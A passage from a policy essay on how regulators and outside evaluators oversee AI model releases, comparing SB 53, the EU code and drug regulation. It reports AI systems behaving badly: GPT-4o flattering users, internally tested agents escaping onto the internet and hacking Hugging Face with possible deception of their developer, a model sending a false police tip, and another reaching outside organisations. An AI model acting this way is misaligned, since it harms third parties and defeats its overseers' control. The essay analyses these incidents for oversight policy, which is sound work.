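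The European code fits this kind of fault better, because it includes serious harm to mental health and harm that a model causes indirectly. But it still requires a report only when somebody has been seriously harmed. By the time OpenAI began its rollback, users had posted examples of dangerous replies, and OpenAI would have had to report only if it had reason to link one of them to an illness or death. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives companies some leeway.

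A company may fix even a reportable fault before the report is due. OpenAI knew by 27 April 2025 that something was wrong with GPT-4o, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 April, after the rollback. Such reports come too late for a regulator to stop the current release, though they can inform its view of the next one.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, so they could release a warmer personality or a new system prompt to everybody without a report. Making a model available mainly to evaluate it isn't deployment under the law, so a company might argue that a small canary release doesn't need a report either.

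Employees can also warn the authorities. SB 53 protects those who do, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents and their warning concerns a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. That protection would have been little use to the testers who thought GPT-4o's manner was slightly off.

### Two incidents that tested the rules

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned what happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

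Arnold and Llerena argue that the law works backwards. Officials would have to know whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether the hack showed a higher risk of catastrophe, before they could tell whether OpenAI owed them a report, yet these are the very things a report is supposed to help them find out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events the government can learn from, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. They also want reports to include more than SB 53 requires, which is only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

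OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

In the other, much smaller incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was running internally, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and a Business Times report. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described the effects of this and similar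 incidents as minimal. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

None of the three laws would clearly have required a report, since nobody was hurt. The case also shows a weakness in the laws' deadlines, which all start when the company learns of an incident or reaches a conclusion about what happened. A developer that takes two months to notice a reportable incident can take another 15 days in California and still be on time, so poor monitoring delays its legal duties. To avoid this, a law could require developers to keep records of what their models do on other people's systems, check those records on a schedule, and tell the affected organisation directly. The Commission already considers record-keeping before an incident essential because evidence is easily lost, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

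### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, require access to their models and order recalls, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose the fines in the table. A further regulation took effect on 10 August. It covers how developers give access, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These steps protect companies from arbitrary fines, but they will probably take longer than a two-day rollout.

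So far the Commission has only asked questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported requests, which went to developers the Commission did not name. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The last of these topics is the most relevant to a staged rollout.

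Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

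Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on these cases, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was a stretch to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market.

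The Commission sees the results of tests, because signatories of the code must send its AI Office a report on each model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The dispute is over whether the Commission can penalise a company for how it ran the tests. That dispute should matter less for a canary, which gives the model to actual users, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

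The AI Office also has limited staff. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Virkkunen (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*) announced plans for extra capacity to evaluate models, which the EU hopes to have working by 2027.

The United States has no comparable AI regulator, but its government can still stop a release, as it effectively did in June 2026 with an order concerning Claude Fable 5, a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills. For a fault like flattery, consumer protection law may be more useful. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers.

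### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

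OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to act, whereas METR can only tell Anthropic, and later the public, what it has found. Still, an evaluator who sees a problem early and can publish without permission gives the company a strong reason to deal with it.

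An evaluator's findings also depend on what the company lets it investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents behind the Hugging Face hack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the researchers to 18 days of the agents' activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They disclosed these limits, but readers could not learn from their findings whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

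There is no public sign that any of these evaluators watches a chatbot update as it spreads from 1% of users to everyone, though METR's staff at Anthropic may have enough access to do so. A delayed report on a rollout would be much less useful than a delayed report on a model's general abilities, because the company might have replaced that version by the time the report came out.

### What could AI oversight borrow from drug regulation?

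| | Drugs in the United States | Chatbots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, plus regular safety reports | Severe incidents only; California also receives regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Shared database | One for all companies, which the public can search | None for the public; California will produce a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
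| Independent analysis | The FDA searches medical records through Sentinel | Evaluators the companies have chosen; the Commission can also test models |
| Power to withdraw | The FDA can withdraw its approval | The Commission can restrict or recall a model; SB 53 relies on fines |

Drug makers must report a serious, unexpected reaction even if they doubt that the drug caused it. Under a similar rule for chatbots, regulators would have learned about GPT-4o's replies on medication before anyone had proved harm, and other developers that train on users' ratings could have checked their own models. But on the imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day, a fault in one of every 100,000 conversations would produce 365,000 reports a year.

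It would make more sense to report each kind of fault once, with its estimated rate, the versions affected and what the company did. A duty to report every paused rollout would be simpler still, but it might make companies reluctant to pause. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies likewise have a reason to skip a risk assessment if doing one creates a duty to report. They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise reports.

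California has part of a shared database. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. The state must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and could be nearly empty if even the Hugging Face hack doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

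A public database could also cover milder faults, such as Sydney's rudeness. The main objection is privacy, since a conversation can identify someone even without a name. Details of a fault could also help attackers or reveal how a company trains its models. The database could leave out the conversations and training methods and still list the model version, the type of fault, the dates and the remedy. Newly discovered security flaws would have to stay confidential until the company fixed them.

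The argument for independent analysis is strongest when a company's own interpretation is convenient for it, as with Merck's VIGOR trial and OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. An outsider might have asked OpenAI for a count of flattering replies. Giving outsiders the conversations would increase the risk of leaks, however. Replaying public conversations avoids this risk, but they are older and less representative. As a compromise, the company could run an outsider's grader on its own computers and share only the totals. The outsider would still need a way to check that the company had run the grader on the right conversations.

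It is less clear who would do this work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports for this approach to work.

Requiring a regulator to approve every chatbot update before release, as the FDA does for each drug before sale, would be impractical. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and a month-long review of each would have delayed them by five months in total. Reviews would also delay fixes for dangerous faults. Companies might hold back small repairs and bundle them into large releases, which are harder to test and reverse.

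The case is stronger for letting a regulator halt a rollout already under way, especially when a company's leaders overrule their staff. But a regulator would usually know less than the company, and a mistaken order could keep millions of people on a worse version. To limit that damage, the regulator could freeze a release at its current share of users for a few days, give its reasons, and let the hold expire unless it found better evidence. The CDC used similar reasoning when it suspended RotaShield. Waiting a few days usually does little harm when most users still have a working older version, unless the new release fixes something dangerous.
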